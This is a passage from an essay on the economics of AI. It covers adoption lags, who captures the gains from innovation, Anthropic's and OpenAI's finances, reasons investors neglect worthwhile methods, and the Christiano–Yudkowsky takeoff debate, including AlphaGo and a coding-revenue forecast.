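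They explain the gap by how poorly AI can substitute for the human work that remains, such as deciding what to build and approving the result. Economists measure this with the *elasticity of substitution*, which is high when one input can easily replace another and close to zero when each is useless without the other. Demirer and colleagues estimate it at 0.25. If we give AI and human work equal weight, purely for illustration, the standard formula with that value is

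output = (½ × *A*^−3 + ½ × *H*^−3)^(−1/3)

where *A* is the work AI does and *H* is the work people do, both starting at 1. Raising *A* by 180%, to 2.8, raises output by only 24%. Even unlimited AI work would raise it by only 26%, because people can't keep up with the rest. With an elasticity of 1, the same increase in *A* would raise output by 67%.

After software is released, someone still has to use it. In four app marketplaces, the researchers found moderately more new apps but no increase in total use. The extra apps may still be better or cheaper than the ones they replaced, and public releases leave out most of the software that companies write for themselves. But someone who looked only at the 180% figure would greatly overestimate what the tools had added to the economy so far.

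### Is regulation to blame?

Kapoor and Narayanan think slow adoption is normal for a technology this broad. Companies have to build products, change how people work and deal with regulation, and each of these limits how fast a new capability can affect the economy. They therefore don't expect rapid, widespread job losses. They make an exception for misuse, because an attacker doesn't have to wait for an organisation to change its procedures.

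The journalist Derek Thompson points out that economic growth has been average, US unemployment is below 5%, and employment has risen even in jobs that seemed easy to automate. These facts count against a sudden upheaval in the labour market, but they don't show that large gains are coming. National figures could stay unchanged for years whether a technology is in the early part of a J-curve or has little to offer.

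Yudkowsky puts more of the blame on government. In the 2021 discussion between Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky, he said that the economy resists new technology, citing, for example, laws that restrict the supply of housing and medical care. He suggested that without such laws, people would already have built the cities for driverless cars mentioned earlier. He also argued that an economy's output depends on many products that need one another, so greatly improving one doesn't raise the total much.

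Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who forecasts AI progress, replied that large gains could come from lightly regulated work such as software, chips and logistics. Suppose such industries make up 20% of the economy and AI doubles their output at no extra cost. Total output then rises 20% at the old prices, even if hospitals and builders change nothing. But this requires customers to want twice as much of what these industries make. If they don't, prices fall, some workers move to other jobs, and the total gain depends on what those workers do next.

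Few rules stop a programmer from releasing an app, yet most of the extra coding on GitHub didn't become extra releases, which suggests that regulation isn't needed to explain a long delay. Cost, uses and expertise also led the list of barriers in American factories. We can't infer much from either finding about medicine or housing, where Yudkowsky's explanation is strongest. Someone judging a medical AI method should find out which rule is holding it back and whether that rule only delays approval or keeps the running cost above break-even.

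### Replies to the forum question

Gwern answered the 2022 question about deep learning's missing value by arguing that much of the value already existed but consumers couldn't see it. When Google Translate switched to neural networks, the translations improved so much that attentive users noticed before Google announced the change, but most people just went on using the site. The site is free, so even a large improvement may not show up as revenue. Gwern also pointed out that technology companies had been excellent investments. Another commenter objected that cloud computing and mobile phones could explain much of that success, and that deep learning hadn't yet created a new category of consumer products.

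Gwern agreed that new kinds of product were scarce and gave reasons they would come slowly. Chips were in short supply, large companies kept their best models private for fear of bad publicity, and few people knew how to apply deep learning in other fields. He joked that most organisations were still finding uses for spreadsheets. The wait for one of the products the questioner had found missing was short. ChatGPT, released in November 2022, could summarise a law on demand.

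In another exchange, a commenter argued instead that the shortage of applications probably meant writing them wasn't hugely profitable, since programmers would otherwise have left other work to do it. Gwern mostly agreed, but he thought automation paid poorly because so little of the surrounding work was automated.

Suppose a process has five steps, automating a step saves $2 per item, and each handover between people and software costs $1.50. Automating one step saves $2 but needs two handovers, so it loses $1. Automating two neighbouring steps still needs only two handovers, so it gains $1, and automating all five gains $7. A manager who controls one step is right to refuse the software, and a programmer who offers to automate only that step will find no buyer, even though the firm would profit from automating several steps together.

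Gwern cites remote work as evidence that organisations miss such changes. Many firms said it was impossible until the pandemic forced them to try it. This case was unusual because customers, suppliers and competitors all had to switch at the same time. A firm that reorganises alone has to keep dealing with others that haven't.

New firms offer a way to check his explanation. They have no old procedures to replace and no working equipment to write off, which is why electric motors spread more easily to new factories. McElheran and colleagues also found that young firms fared better with AI than older ones. In the five-step example, a new firm could automate everything from the start and charge up to $7 less per item than established rivals. If no one has tried this, the method may well be neglected. If several competent new firms have tried and couldn't undercut the established ones, old habits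 probably aren't holding the method back.

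## Who keeps the gain once a method is useful

A method can be cheap, reliable and popular and still earn its seller very little, because rivals can copy it. The household-claims tool in the earlier insurance example saves insurers $2 a claim, costs $1 to run and sells for $1.50. On 20 million claims a year, the seller makes $10 million and the insurers gain $10 million. If a rival copies the tool and the two sellers undercut each other until the price is $1.05, the tool still creates $20 million of value a year, but the insurers keep $19 million of it. The sellers' share of that value falls from 50% to 5%. If they split the sales evenly, the first seller needs 20 years, instead of one, to recover the $10 million it spent building the tool.

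A company that owns something the sellers need may take most of the gain instead. Suppose both sellers need claims records that only one company owns, and it charges them $0.80 a claim. Their running cost is now $1.80 a claim, and competition keeps the price at $1.85. Each year the owner of the records gets $16 million, the insurers get $3 million, and the two sellers share $1 million.

An investor who foresaw either outcome would be right to turn down a tool that creates $20 million of value a year. But if the rival needed two years to copy it, the first seller would make $20 million in that time, twice what it spent.

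### Why inventors often lose out

The economist David Teece argued in *Profiting from technological innovation* (1986) that when imitation is easy, the profits from an invention may go to the owners of *complementary assets*, the other things needed to bring it to market, such as factories, distribution and after-sales service.

His standard example, which he retells in *Capturing Value From Technological Innovation*, is the CAT scanner. The British company EMI invented it and introduced it in the United States in 1973. EMI had lost its lead within six years and left the business by the eighth, while later entrants went on making money from scanners.

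Teece looks at three things to predict who will profit:

- **How easily others can copy the invention.** Coca-Cola can keep its syrup formula secret, but nobody could keep others from using the simplex algorithm, a mathematical method for finding the best way to allocate resources.
- **Whether the industry has settled on a standard design.** Before it does, an imitator can improve on the inventor's version and set the standard. Afterwards, companies compete mainly on price.
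- **Who controls the complementary assets.** Many factories can make running shoes, so none of them can demand much of the profit. A supplier with a specialised asset that few others have is in a stronger position.

AI developers can keep a model secret while selling access to it, but rivals can still build something similar. Dubach's *AI Models Are the New Rebar* reports that Alibaba's Qwen 3.5-35B matches Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 on some benchmarks and costs $0.10 per million input tokens, compared with $3.00 for Sonnet. Qwen may still do worse on a customer's work, but a 97% lower price is a strong reason to try it.

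AI developers also depend on companies that own complementary assets. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* (2026) reports that Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic and that, along with Microsoft, they sell it computing power, resell Claude and compete with it. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) estimates that partner fees and marketing took 19 cents of each dollar of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026. That comes to about $3.1 billion, more than the $2.4 billion Anthropic spent running Claude for its customers. Some of the money paid for ordinary marketing, so the resellers' share was smaller, but their access to customers is clearly valuable.

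### How much innovators usually keep

In *Schumpeterian Profits and the Alchemist Fallacy* (2005), the economist William Nordhaus concluded that producers across the US economy kept only a minuscule fraction of the benefits of technological advances between 1948 and 2001. In the 2004 version of the paper, he put the share at about 2.2%.

Nordhaus compared profits with productivity. When a new technology lowers costs, companies can keep their prices up and make more profit, unless competition forces them to pass the savings on to customers. If innovators kept most of the gain, profits should have risen strongly with productivity. They rose only slightly, which suggested that innovators kept about 7% of the benefit at first. He also estimated that this extra profit faded by about 20% a year as others caught up.

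With these numbers, if an invention is worth $100 million a year, the innovator keeps $7 million in the first year, $5.6 million in the second, $4.5 million in the third, and so on. After ten years it has kept about $31 million of $1 billion, or 3.1%, and after 20 years about $35 million of $2 billion, or 1.7%. The share falls because the invention is still useful long after the extra profit has gone.

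The estimate is an average over the whole economy, so it doesn't show what a particular company can expect. A drug company with a strong patent may keep far more. Productivity gains that nobody could have charged for, such as those from publicly funded research, lower the average. Nordhaus counted only profits above a normal return on investment, so the captured share excludes inventors' salaries.

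Still, the estimate is a useful check on business plans. A company that keeps 2.2% of the benefit it creates would have to create about $450 billion of benefit to make $10 billion of extra profit. A founder who expects to keep half the benefit should be able to explain what will stop others from copying the product.

### How profitable models can add up to a loss

People who argue about whether AI companies make money often have different measures in mind:

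- *Revenue* is what customers pay.
- *Gross margin* is the share of revenue left after the cost of serving customers, which for an AI company is mostly computing.
- *Profit on a model over its life* is everything the model earns after serving costs, minus what it cost to develop.
- *Company profit* is revenue minus all of the company's costs in a given year, including research on models it hasn't released yet.

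Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues that a company can make money on every model and still report growing losses. In his simplified example, which Dubach explains in *AI Models as Standalone P&Ls*, each model earns twice its training cost, but the company is already paying for a much more expensive successor.

Suppose a company trains one model a year and sells it throughout the following year. After the cost of serving customers, each model earns twice what it cost to train, and each new model costs five times as much to train as the one before.

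| Year | Training the next model | Earnings from the current model | Company result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100 million (model A) | none | −$100 million |
| 2 | $500 million (model B) | $200 million (model A) | −$300 million |
| 3 | $2.5 billion (model C) | $1 billion (model B) | −$1.5 billion |
| 4 | $12.5 billion (model D) | $5 billion (model C) | −$7.5 billion |

Models A, B and C all double the company's money, yet its losses grow every year. The general rule is

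company result = last year's training cost × (*m* − *g*)

where *m* is what a model earns for each dollar of training and *g* is the cost of the next model divided by the cost of the current one. Here *m* is 2 and *g* is 5, so the company loses $3 for every dollar it spent on training the year before.

If training costs then level off, *g* drops to 1. In year 5, model D earns $25 billion while the next model costs another $12.5 billion, so the company makes $12.5 billion, more than the $9.4 billion it has lost so far.

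If a rival releases a better model after three months and customers leave, Model D earns only a quarter of what the company expected, or $6.25 billion, and loses $6.25 billion over its life. That loss is about twice the combined $3.1 billion profit from Models A, B and C. If every later model also lasts only three months, *m* is 0.5, and the company loses money every year even if training costs stop rising.

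The reason training costs stop growing also matters. If every developer reaches a technical limit at about the same time, they can all cut back, although rivals may then catch up and start a price war. If one company cuts back alone, its rivals will probably overtake it. If customers won't pay more for a better model, model D might earn only $5 billion, the same as model C, and never recover its $12.5 billion cost.

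### Did GPT-5 pay for itself?

*Can AI companies become profitable?* (Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho, Epoch AI, 2026) tests the claim on OpenAI's GPT-5. OpenAI doesn't publish accounts for individual models, so the paper estimates the revenue and costs of everything OpenAI sold while GPT-5 was its main model, from August to December 2025. The estimates rely mostly on press reports and statements by OpenAI and its staff.

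OpenAI had an estimated $6 billion in revenue and spent an estimated $4 billion on computing to serve paying and free users. This left about $2 billion, a gross margin of roughly 30%. After staff, marketing and office costs, OpenAI roughly broke even, before paying for any research. It also owed Microsoft about 20% of its revenue under a separate agreement.

OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development in the four months before GPT-5's release. Dividing the $2 billion by that gives an *m* of about 0.4, so GPT-5 did not pay for itself on this measure. At $500 million a month, it would have needed ten months as OpenAI's main model to do so, but it had only four.

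Sevilla and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of four months is somewhat arbitrary. Earlier research also helped produce GPT-5, which would make its true cost higher, while some of the $5 billion will help future models. When they included GPT-5.2, the next model, gross profit rose to about $4 billion by February 2026, but research costs rose to more than $7 billion. Epoch AI discloses commercial relationships with OpenAI and Anthropic, and neither company reviewed the analysis.

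OpenAI replaced GPT-5 quickly partly because of competition, since Google's Gemini 3 Pro had arguably overtaken its base model within three months. But OpenAI's customers didn't leave in large numbers. By the same estimates, OpenAI's revenue rose from about $1.7 billion in December to $2.1 billion in February. Being overtaken seems to have hurt OpenAI mainly by making it pay for a replacement sooner, a cost that the example with model D leaves out.

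### OpenAI's finances

OpenAI's revenue rose from $3.7 billion in 2024 to $13.07 billion in 2025, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* (2026). The $21 billion loss is revenue minus $34 billion of spending. Zitron (2026) reported a larger loss of about $38.5 billion for the same year in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*, based on leaked audited documents that he says the *Financial Times* verified. The additional $17.5 billion must come from other items, probably including an accounting charge for investors' convertible rights, which reportedly made up half of OpenAI's net loss in the first half of 2025.

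Figures for 2026 are less reliable because they come from unnamed sources. The two reported operating losses for the third quarter, $10.9 billion and $13.5 billion, may well be compatible. PYMNTS gives an "adjusted" operating margin of −109%, which matches the lower figure on revenue of $10 billion. According to Fakti's *OpenAI Faces Financial Difficulties* (2026), the higher figure includes stock-based pay, which companies often leave out of adjusted figures.

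OpenAI expects to use $45 billion of cash in 2026, roughly 80% more than it had forecast, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026). It expects to use another $40 billion in 2027, while revenue triples to $105 billion. The article also relies on unnamed sources, and OpenAI did not immediately respond to Reuters' request for comment, according to CNA's *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026). OpenAI reportedly had more than $100 billion in cash at the end of September, enough for about two years at that rate.

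Revenue plus the cash used up roughly equals total spending. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI revoit ses chiffres à la hausse* (2026) gives both the 2025 cash figure, $8 billion, and the 2026 revenue forecast.

| Year | Revenue | Cash used up | Implied spending | Growth in spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $13 billion | $8 billion | $21 billion | |
| 2026 (forecast) | $35 billion | $45 billion | $80 billion | 3.8 times |
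| 2027 (forecast) | $105 billion | $40 billion | $145 billion | 1.8 times |

OpenAI is therefore planning for spending to grow much more slowly than revenue in 2027, roughly as in the example when training costs level off. There is some reason to doubt this plan because, although OpenAI has raised its 2026 revenue forecast by 16%, its forecast of cash use was far too low.

### Anthropic's finances

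More is known about Anthropic because it had to publish a prospectus, its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), before selling shares to the public. US companies normally have to include audited annual accounts in a prospectus, while half-year and quarterly figures are usually unaudited.

Anthropic had revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026. Tom's Hardware calculates that 85% of it was left after the cost of serving customers, up from 12% a year earlier, and that 66%, or nearly $11 billion, was left after also subtracting partner fees and marketing. Anthropic still made an operating loss of $693 million, so it must have spent more than $11 billion on everything else, mostly research and development. As in the example, the current models earned a large surplus and the company spent all of it, mostly on future models.

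The 85% figure depends on how Anthropic divides its computing costs between research and serving customers. It uses the same computers for both and doesn't disclose the split. If $2 billion of the roughly $6 billion assigned to research and internal use was actually spent on serving customers, the figure would be 73%.

Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, but its operations brought in about $2.6 billion of cash, according to Tom's Hardware. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi notes that the company had raised $141 billion by the end of June 2026 and still had about $132 billion. He considers it profitable for the purposes that matter most.

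OpenAI's reported gross margin of 33% for 2025 includes the cost of serving free users, while Anthropic's 85% does not, so comparing them without adjusting for that difference is misleading.

| | OpenAI, 2025 | Anthropic, first half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Gross margin, counting free users | 33% | at least 81% |
| Gross margin, leaving them out | about 66% | 85% |

About half of OpenAI's serving costs in 2025 came from users who paid nothing. The figures also cover different periods. Anthropic's margin was only 12% in the first half of 2025, so OpenAI's may also have changed a lot since then.

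Anthropic's largest risk is the computing power it has already ordered. Tom's Hardware estimates that the company's five largest contracts will cost an average of $103 billion a year once suppliers deliver the capacity. At its third-quarter pace, Anthropic takes in $68 billion a year. Outside estimates put its total commitments at up to $807 billion, but that figure combines firm obligations with spending that may never happen, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026). For example, Muppidi and Hirsch report in *7 figures to figure out Anthropic's business* that Anthropic can cancel one deal with SpaceX at 90 days' notice from 2027, while a $110 billion deal with Amazon runs until 2036.

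Contracts like these make it harder to profit from a slowdown. In the example, the company starts making money as soon as it stops increasing its training budget. But a company that has promised to buy five times as much computing has to pay for it even if it doesn't train a bigger model.

### Are the losses an investment?

Anthropic's recent results are the best evidence that they are. In the first half of 2026 it had nearly $11 billion left after serving costs, partner fees and marketing, well above its entire 2025 computing bill of $7.3 billion. The comparison is rough, because it leaves out researchers' pay and because some of the revenue came from models that Anthropic finished training in 2026. But it suggests an *m* above 1, unlike the estimate for GPT-5. Anthropic was also profitable in the second quarter of 2026, whereas in 2025 the critic Ed Zitron could write, in *Why everybody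 is losing money on AI*, that no model developer was.

Large early losses are also common among companies that later make money. Sevilla and colleagues cite Uber, which lost $32.5 billion over 14 years before its first profitable year in 2023. They expect marketing costs to grow more slowly than revenue, and they note that an industry with few sellers can be very profitable. However, many companies with large early losses never recovered them.

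The case against AI developers keeping the gain rests on competition. David Cahn of the venture capital firm Sequoia compared airlines with the data centres that rent out AI chips, and Dubach extends the comparison to AI developers. Developers and airlines both have high fixed costs and low running costs, so a company with spare capacity gains from almost any sale above its running cost, and rivals keep cutting prices. Airlines made a combined net margin of only 0.8% between 1945 and 2000, despite being very useful to their passengers. Dubach adds that switching to another AI model takes only two changed lines of code. Some firms also have to test the new model on their own work, but even for them switching is much easier than replacing most business software.

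Anthropic's gross margin of 85% shows that its prices are still well above its running costs. But a shortage of computing power may be keeping that margin high. Anthropic says customers have consistently wanted more computing than it could supply, and a seller that can't meet demand has little reason to cut prices. Anthropic also warns that its margins may shrink when new hardware arrives before the revenue to pay for it.

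Anthropic's customers have mostly stayed so far. By September 2026, the customers it had a year earlier were spending about nine times as much in total, even after accounting for those who left, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). But about a quarter of its revenue comes from five customers, and many customers have no long-term contract, so revenue could fall substantially if a few large customers switched.

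More revenue growth won't settle the question, because both sides expect it. Neither will another profitable quarter, since a company can always produce one by cutting research and may lose its customers a year later. Three other kinds of evidence would be more useful:

1. **Gross margins once computing is plentiful.** If they stay high when several developers have spare capacity, something other than the shortage is protecting them. If they fall towards zero, the airline comparison is a good one.
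2. **Earnings and development costs for each model.** Neither company publishes these. An *m* that stays above 1 for several models in a row would support Amodei, especially if each new model faced strong rivals. An *m* below 1 would mean that developers lose money on the models themselves, and that slower growth in training costs wouldn't be enough to make them profitable.
3. **What customers do when a developer falls behind.** If they stay for a year with a model that is no longer the best, developers can spend less on the race and still make money. If they leave within months, most of the gain will go to users and to the companies that sell the chips and computing power.

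## Why investors may leave a worthwhile method alone

A method may break even for its users, have fewer users than an ordinary adoption lag can explain, and let a seller keep enough of the gain to repay an investor. Anyone who calls such a method neglected still has to explain why nobody has funded it. Economists have described several situations in which every investor acts sensibly and a worthwhile project still goes unfunded.

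### Finding out costs money

The joke about the $100 bill suggests that people look for mispriced opportunities only if they expect to find some. In *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (1980), Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz argued that because looking costs money, prices have to stay wrong by enough to pay the people who correct them.

Suppose an investor hears about 20 AI methods. One would earn $8 million and the other 19 would earn nothing. To tell them apart, the investor has to hire specialists and rebuild each system, which costs $500,000 per method. Checking all 20 would cost $10 million, more than the one good method would earn, so the investor ignores them all. A specialist who can check each method for $50,000 would spend $1 million and make a $7 million profit.

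Whether the good method counts as neglected depends on who is looking for it. The specialist can find it at a profit, but for the investor the search would cost more than it is worth. Even the specialist may not do the research if rivals can see which method she funds and copy her. If copying cuts her profit before research costs from $8 million to $800,000, spending $1 million on research would leave her with a $200,000 loss.

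A claim that a method is neglected is more believable from someone who can say what they know about it and why others would find that knowledge hard to get.

### Right too soon

In *The Limits of Arbitrage* (1997), Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny explained why investors may pass up a share even when they know it is underpriced. They pointed out that professional investors mostly manage other people's money, and their clients judge them by recent results. Suppose a fund knows that a share is worth $100 and buys it at $60. The price then drops to $40. The clients see that they have lost a third of their money and withdraw the rest, so the fund has to sell at $40, even though the share is now a better bargain than when the fund bought it. A fund that fears this will buy less of the share, so the share stays underpriced for longer.

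Backers of venture funds usually commit their money for about a decade, so they can't withdraw it like this. But a start-up can run into a similar problem when it needs more cash. Suppose a start-up will lose $5 million a year for three years and then be worth $40 million. An early backer has $10 million, enough for two years, and would end up with a stake worth $30 million. Someone else has to supply the last $5 million after two years, when the company has so far only lost money.

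If the chance of finding that person is one in two, the early backer's stake is worth $15 million on average, and investing makes sense. If the chance is one in four, the stake is worth $7.5 million, and the backer should refuse even though they are certain the method works. A backer with $15 million could ignore everyone else's opinion and gain $25 million. So methods that need long, steady funding are more likely to be neglected when few of the people who understand them are rich.

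### Nothing to buy or sell short

An investor can buy a share that seems too cheap or sell short one that seems too expensive, which means borrowing shares, selling them, and hoping to buy them back for less. A research idea usually has no shares, so someone who thinks a fashionable method is overrated can't bet against it, and someone who thinks an obscure method is underrated has to find or start a company that uses it.

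Shares in a large company are a poor way to invest in a single method. If a method adds $1 billion to the value of a company worth $2 trillion, the shares rise by 0.05%, and a $10,000 stake gains $5.

Selling the idea itself is difficult too. As the economist Kenneth Arrow explained in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962), buyers can't tell what an idea is worth until they hear it, and once they have heard it, they no longer need to pay. A patent can solve this, but an inventor may struggle to enforce one on a training technique that a rival can use in private.

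### Companies with something to lose

Arrow's paper also explains why an established company may ignore a method that would suit it well. Suppose a company earns $100 million a year from a translation service. A new AI method would replace that service and earn $120 million a year, but it would cost $30 million a year to develop. The company would spend $30 million to earn an extra $20 million, so it declines. A newcomer that took over the market would spend the same $30 million and earn the whole $120 million.

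This explains why one company ignores a method, but not why the whole field does. For that, newcomers must also lack something they need, such as data, computing power or access to customers. Once the established company expects a newcomer to succeed, it stands to lose the $100 million anyway, so its choice becomes $120 million or nothing. A company can therefore hold back a method for years and then rush to release it as soon as a rival appears.

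### Researchers follow their tools

Investors mostly choose among methods that researchers have already developed, and researchers have their own reasons to avoid some ideas. Sara Hooker argued in *The Hardware Lottery* (2020) that an idea can succeed because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives.

Suppose method B needs half as many calculations as method A, but today's chips are designed for A and perform B's calculations at a tenth of the speed. B then takes five times as long. A doctoral student who chose B would finish fewer experiments, publish less, and have to persuade reviewers who know only A. Each student therefore has good reason to choose A, and nobody writes the software or designs the chip that would make B twice as fast as A.

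B is early for any one researcher, but it might be neglected for a funder who could pay for the chip, if enough people would use it to cover the cost. It is hard to say how often this happens, because ideas that lose this way never get the experiments that would show whether they were any good.

### Crowded fields and empty ones

These mechanisms explain how investors could neglect a worthwhile method, but not how often they do. Christiano and Yudkowsky disagreed about that in their 2021 debate over how suddenly AI would transform the world. Christiano expected the world economy to double over some four-year period before it first doubled in a single year. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reports that the economy currently takes about 25 years to double, and that Christiano still gave a sudden change about a one-in-three chance.

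One argument for gradual change depends on investors noticing valuable methods. If an AI system could transform the economy, a slightly worse version would already be worth a fortune, so somebody would have built and sold that one first. Yudkowsky objected that this leaves no room for what the investor Peter Thiel calls secrets, things people could find out but hardly anyone knows. If a hugely valuable approach can go unnoticed, the first version anybody builds may already be very powerful.

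Christiano argued that secrets survive, and big jumps happen, where few people work because little is at stake. He also argued that progress in a field becomes smoother as more money goes into it. His examples of smooth progress were translation, image recognition and self-driving cars, where many people had worked for years and progress had been slow and difficult. He estimated that spending on AI research and development was about $10 billion a year in 2021 and expected it to reach trillions eventually.

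More teams could make progress smoother. Suppose a field has one team, which each year has an even chance of doubling performance or achieving nothing. The average gain is 50% a year, but the actual gain is always 0% or 100%. If the field instead has 100 teams, each with an even chance of adding one percentage point, the average gain is still 50%, but in about 19 years out of 20 the actual gain is between 40% and 60%. Progress is this smooth only if the teams' results are independent and no single team can find something worth 100 points, which Yudkowsky doubted.

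Yudkowsky first answered that even financial markets, where anyone can trade within seconds, react late. During the debate, share prices were falling over the troubles of Evergrande, a Chinese property company he had been reading about for weeks. He thought markets had also reacted late to Covid and the mortgage crisis. Far fewer people can act on an opportunity in AI research, so he saw no reason to expect a quicker reaction there.

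Evergrande is weak evidence for this. Christiano noted that the market had fallen only 1.5% since the previous Friday, after drifting down 2.5% over two weeks, and Yudkowsky agreed that 2% was close to noise. A sudden fall also doesn't prove that traders were slow, since they may have known about Evergrande's debts for weeks and expected a rescue. The comparison with research is stronger, because nobody can sell a research programme short.

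His second answer was that having 95% of a technology may give you almost none of its impact. An artificial bacterium that can do everything except reproduce doesn't have 95% of the effect of one that can. He knew of no cryptocurrency from the year before Bitcoin that used 95% of Bitcoin's ideas and handled 10% as many transactions. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of an imaginary AI whose IQ triples every year. When its IQ goes from 5 to 15, the only result is a paper in a minor journal, but when it goes from 66 to 200, the AI transforms society. The document firm in the earlier example had a similar threshold, because raising accuracy from 90% to 94% was worth nothing to it.

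The third answer was that a prototype doesn't need a profitable predecessor. The Wright brothers' aircraft and the first nuclear reactor belonged to large fields, transport and weapons, but most of the money in those fields was going elsewhere. In Yudkowsky's view, heavy spending across a field doesn't show that anyone has spent much on the part that turns out to matter.

Christiano replied that the Wright brothers' aircraft had to get much better before it was important, which was also why so few people were working on it, and that aircraft were an industry by the time they mattered. He accepted that the atomic bomb was a more sudden change than almost any other, but pointed out that it came from a country that accounted for about 35% of the world's munitions spending. He asked for other examples with as sudden an impact, and thought hardly anyone could find them.

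Neither man's examples settled the matter. Astral Codex Ten calls this kind of exchange "reference class tennis", in which each side answers one analogy with another. A proper test would need a full list of technologies, chosen without knowing how they turned out.

The two positions can both be true at different stages of a method's development. The prototype may be a secret, while the long and expensive work of making it useful happens in public with many competitors. An investor should therefore find out how many capable teams are working on the particular method and how much money they have, because total spending on AI is a poor guide to either.

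### How far ahead was AlphaGo?

Yudkowsky and Christiano tried to settle part of their dispute using Go as an example. Yudkowsky thought AlphaGo had broken the trend and surprised the field. Christiano thought the jump was smaller than people remembered, and was possible only because hardly anybody had been spending money on Go programs.

A stone is the handicap that a stronger Go player gives a weaker one. A graph from 2014 showed Go programs improving by about one stone a year since 1980. The AlphaGo version that beat the professional Fan Hui was four or five stones stronger than the best programs of four years earlier, and roughly one of those stones came from using more computing power during the game. This gain was close to the earlier trend.

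But AlphaGo was a prototype, and it kept improving. Christiano estimated that its self-taught successor, which he called AlphaZero, gained about eight more stones. That put it seven to ten stones ahead of the trend, and he attributed about three of those to extra computing. He suggested calling it six years ahead of schedule and was willing to grant it a lead of about five years over the nearest competitor.

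Yudkowsky distrusted measuring skill in stones, because a small difference in stones can mean a large difference in skill among top professionals. He also worried that someone had picked, in hindsight, a measure that made the jump seem predictable. He preferred *Elo*, a rating system in which a player rated 200 points above an opponent should score about 76% against them.

Christiano explained that his stones were really a fixed number of Elo points, and redid the calculation in Elo:

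| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| AlphaZero's lead over the best program of 2012 | about 3,200 points |
| Usual rate of progress | about 200 points a year |
| Years of usual progress in that lead | 16 |
| Years that had actually passed | 5 |
| Years ahead of schedule | 11 |

He subtracted at least two years for better hardware. Ratings also tend to exaggerate differences when a program plays mainly against versions of itself, and allowing for this brought the figure to between seven and nine years. He then settled on ten years as his best guess overall, and agreed that this was much more than five.

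The revision favours Yudkowsky on the size of the jump, but it doesn't refute Christiano's explanation that a large team had entered a field of small ones. Yudkowsky replied that one could have been equally reassuring beforehand by pointing out that companies were already spending billions on better software. Yet no other team of about 15 people with access to a large company's chips was building a system like AlphaGo. The same could be true of a more important technology.

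Neither man had foreseen the result. Yudkowsky recalled that skilled forecasters had given AlphaGo a 20% chance of beating the champion Lee Sedol, and that he hadn't disagreed at the time.

The Go case shows how far a well-funded team can get in a field where few others are working. But few people worked on Go because there was little money in it. An investor needs a field that is just as uncrowded but produces results people would pay for. Christiano argues that such fields are rare because they attract investment.

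### A forecast about coding tools

Christiano and Yudkowsky didn't agree on a bet about coding tools during the debate, but Christiano gave rough estimates for Codex, a code-writing model that OpenAI had just released. He thought the first version was almost useless, and suggested that its value might climb quickly to less than $10 million a year and then double every year. Five doublings would bring it to less than about $320 million a year in 2026. Yudkowsky said he would have no right to be very surprised by five years of stagnation, or by a leap within two years that put the technology in the hands of programmers everywhere.

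Anthropic released a preview of its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025 and made it generally available that May. The first two revenue figures below are Anthropic's own, reported in Ghaffary's *Surprise coding breakthrough that made Anthropic into an AI juggernaut*. The others come from Huxiu's *OpenAI Codex活跃用户破2000万，Claude Code增速放缓* (2026). All are annual rates, meaning recent revenue scaled up to a full year.

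| Date | Claude Code revenue, annual rate | Most the forecast implied |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | $1 billion | $160 million |
| February 2026 | $2.5 billion | $320 million |
| End of March 2026 | over $6 billion | $320 million |
| End of April 2026 | over $10 billion | $320 million |
| June 2026 | over $14 billion | $320 million |

By June, this one product was earning about 44 times the forecast. To grow from $10 million in September 2021 to $14 billion in June 2026, revenue would have to double about every five and a half months. Rojas (2026), in *Enterprise coding spending reached $34 billion this year*, puts businesses' total spending on coding tools at more than 100 times the forecast, in a market that barely existed two years earlier.

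The comparison isn't exact, because Claude Code is a rival's product and does far more of the work by itself than the 2021 Codex did. Christiano was also estimating value rather than revenue, which probably makes his error larger, since customers normally keep some of the value themselves. His number was much too low, even for a rough guess made in conversation.

The miss is less clearly evidence against Christiano's wider view. He expected AI to become steadily more valuable in many industries and to attract rapidly growing investment. He also said that slow growth in AI overall would be significant evidence for Yudkowsky's side. Growth has been fast, so on that question the evidence favours Christiano.

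Christiano and Yudkowsky also discussed a test based on the shape of the growth. Christiano would win if income from Codex rose as a smooth exponential, and Yudkowsky if it was jumpier, but they didn't work out how to measure this. Claude Code's revenue didn't grow at a steady rate. It more than doubled between February and the end of March, rose by about two-thirds in April, and then slowed. According to Huxiu, the tracking firm TickerTrends put Claude Code's growth at only 5.2% in the four weeks to August 10, compared with 20.8% for OpenAI's current coding agent, also called Codex.

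Revenue has grown more smoothly for whole companies. You and Bye (2026), in *An update on AI’s most important number*, combine the revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic so that customers who switch between them don't distort the growth rate. The total tripled in 2024, more than quadrupled in 2025, and then rose from $30 billion to $105 billion a year by August 2026, a factor of 3.5. They call this growth remarkably robust. Christiano could cite the total to support his view, while Yudkowsky could cite the single product. Combining products usually makes a graph smoother, so the two would have had to agree in advance on what to measure.

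The history of Claude Code also gives some support to both Yudkowsky and Christiano. Boris Cherny, an Anthropic employee, developed it as a side project, and Ghaffary reports that Dario Amodei was surprised by how many of the company's engineers took it up. In this it resembles the prototypes Yudkowsky describes, which start away from where most of the money is going. But the coding tools Cursor and Microsoft's Copilot were already popular with programmers, so Claude Code had commercially successful predecessors, as Christiano would expect. He had predicted that poor coding assistants would be followed by slightly less poor ones.

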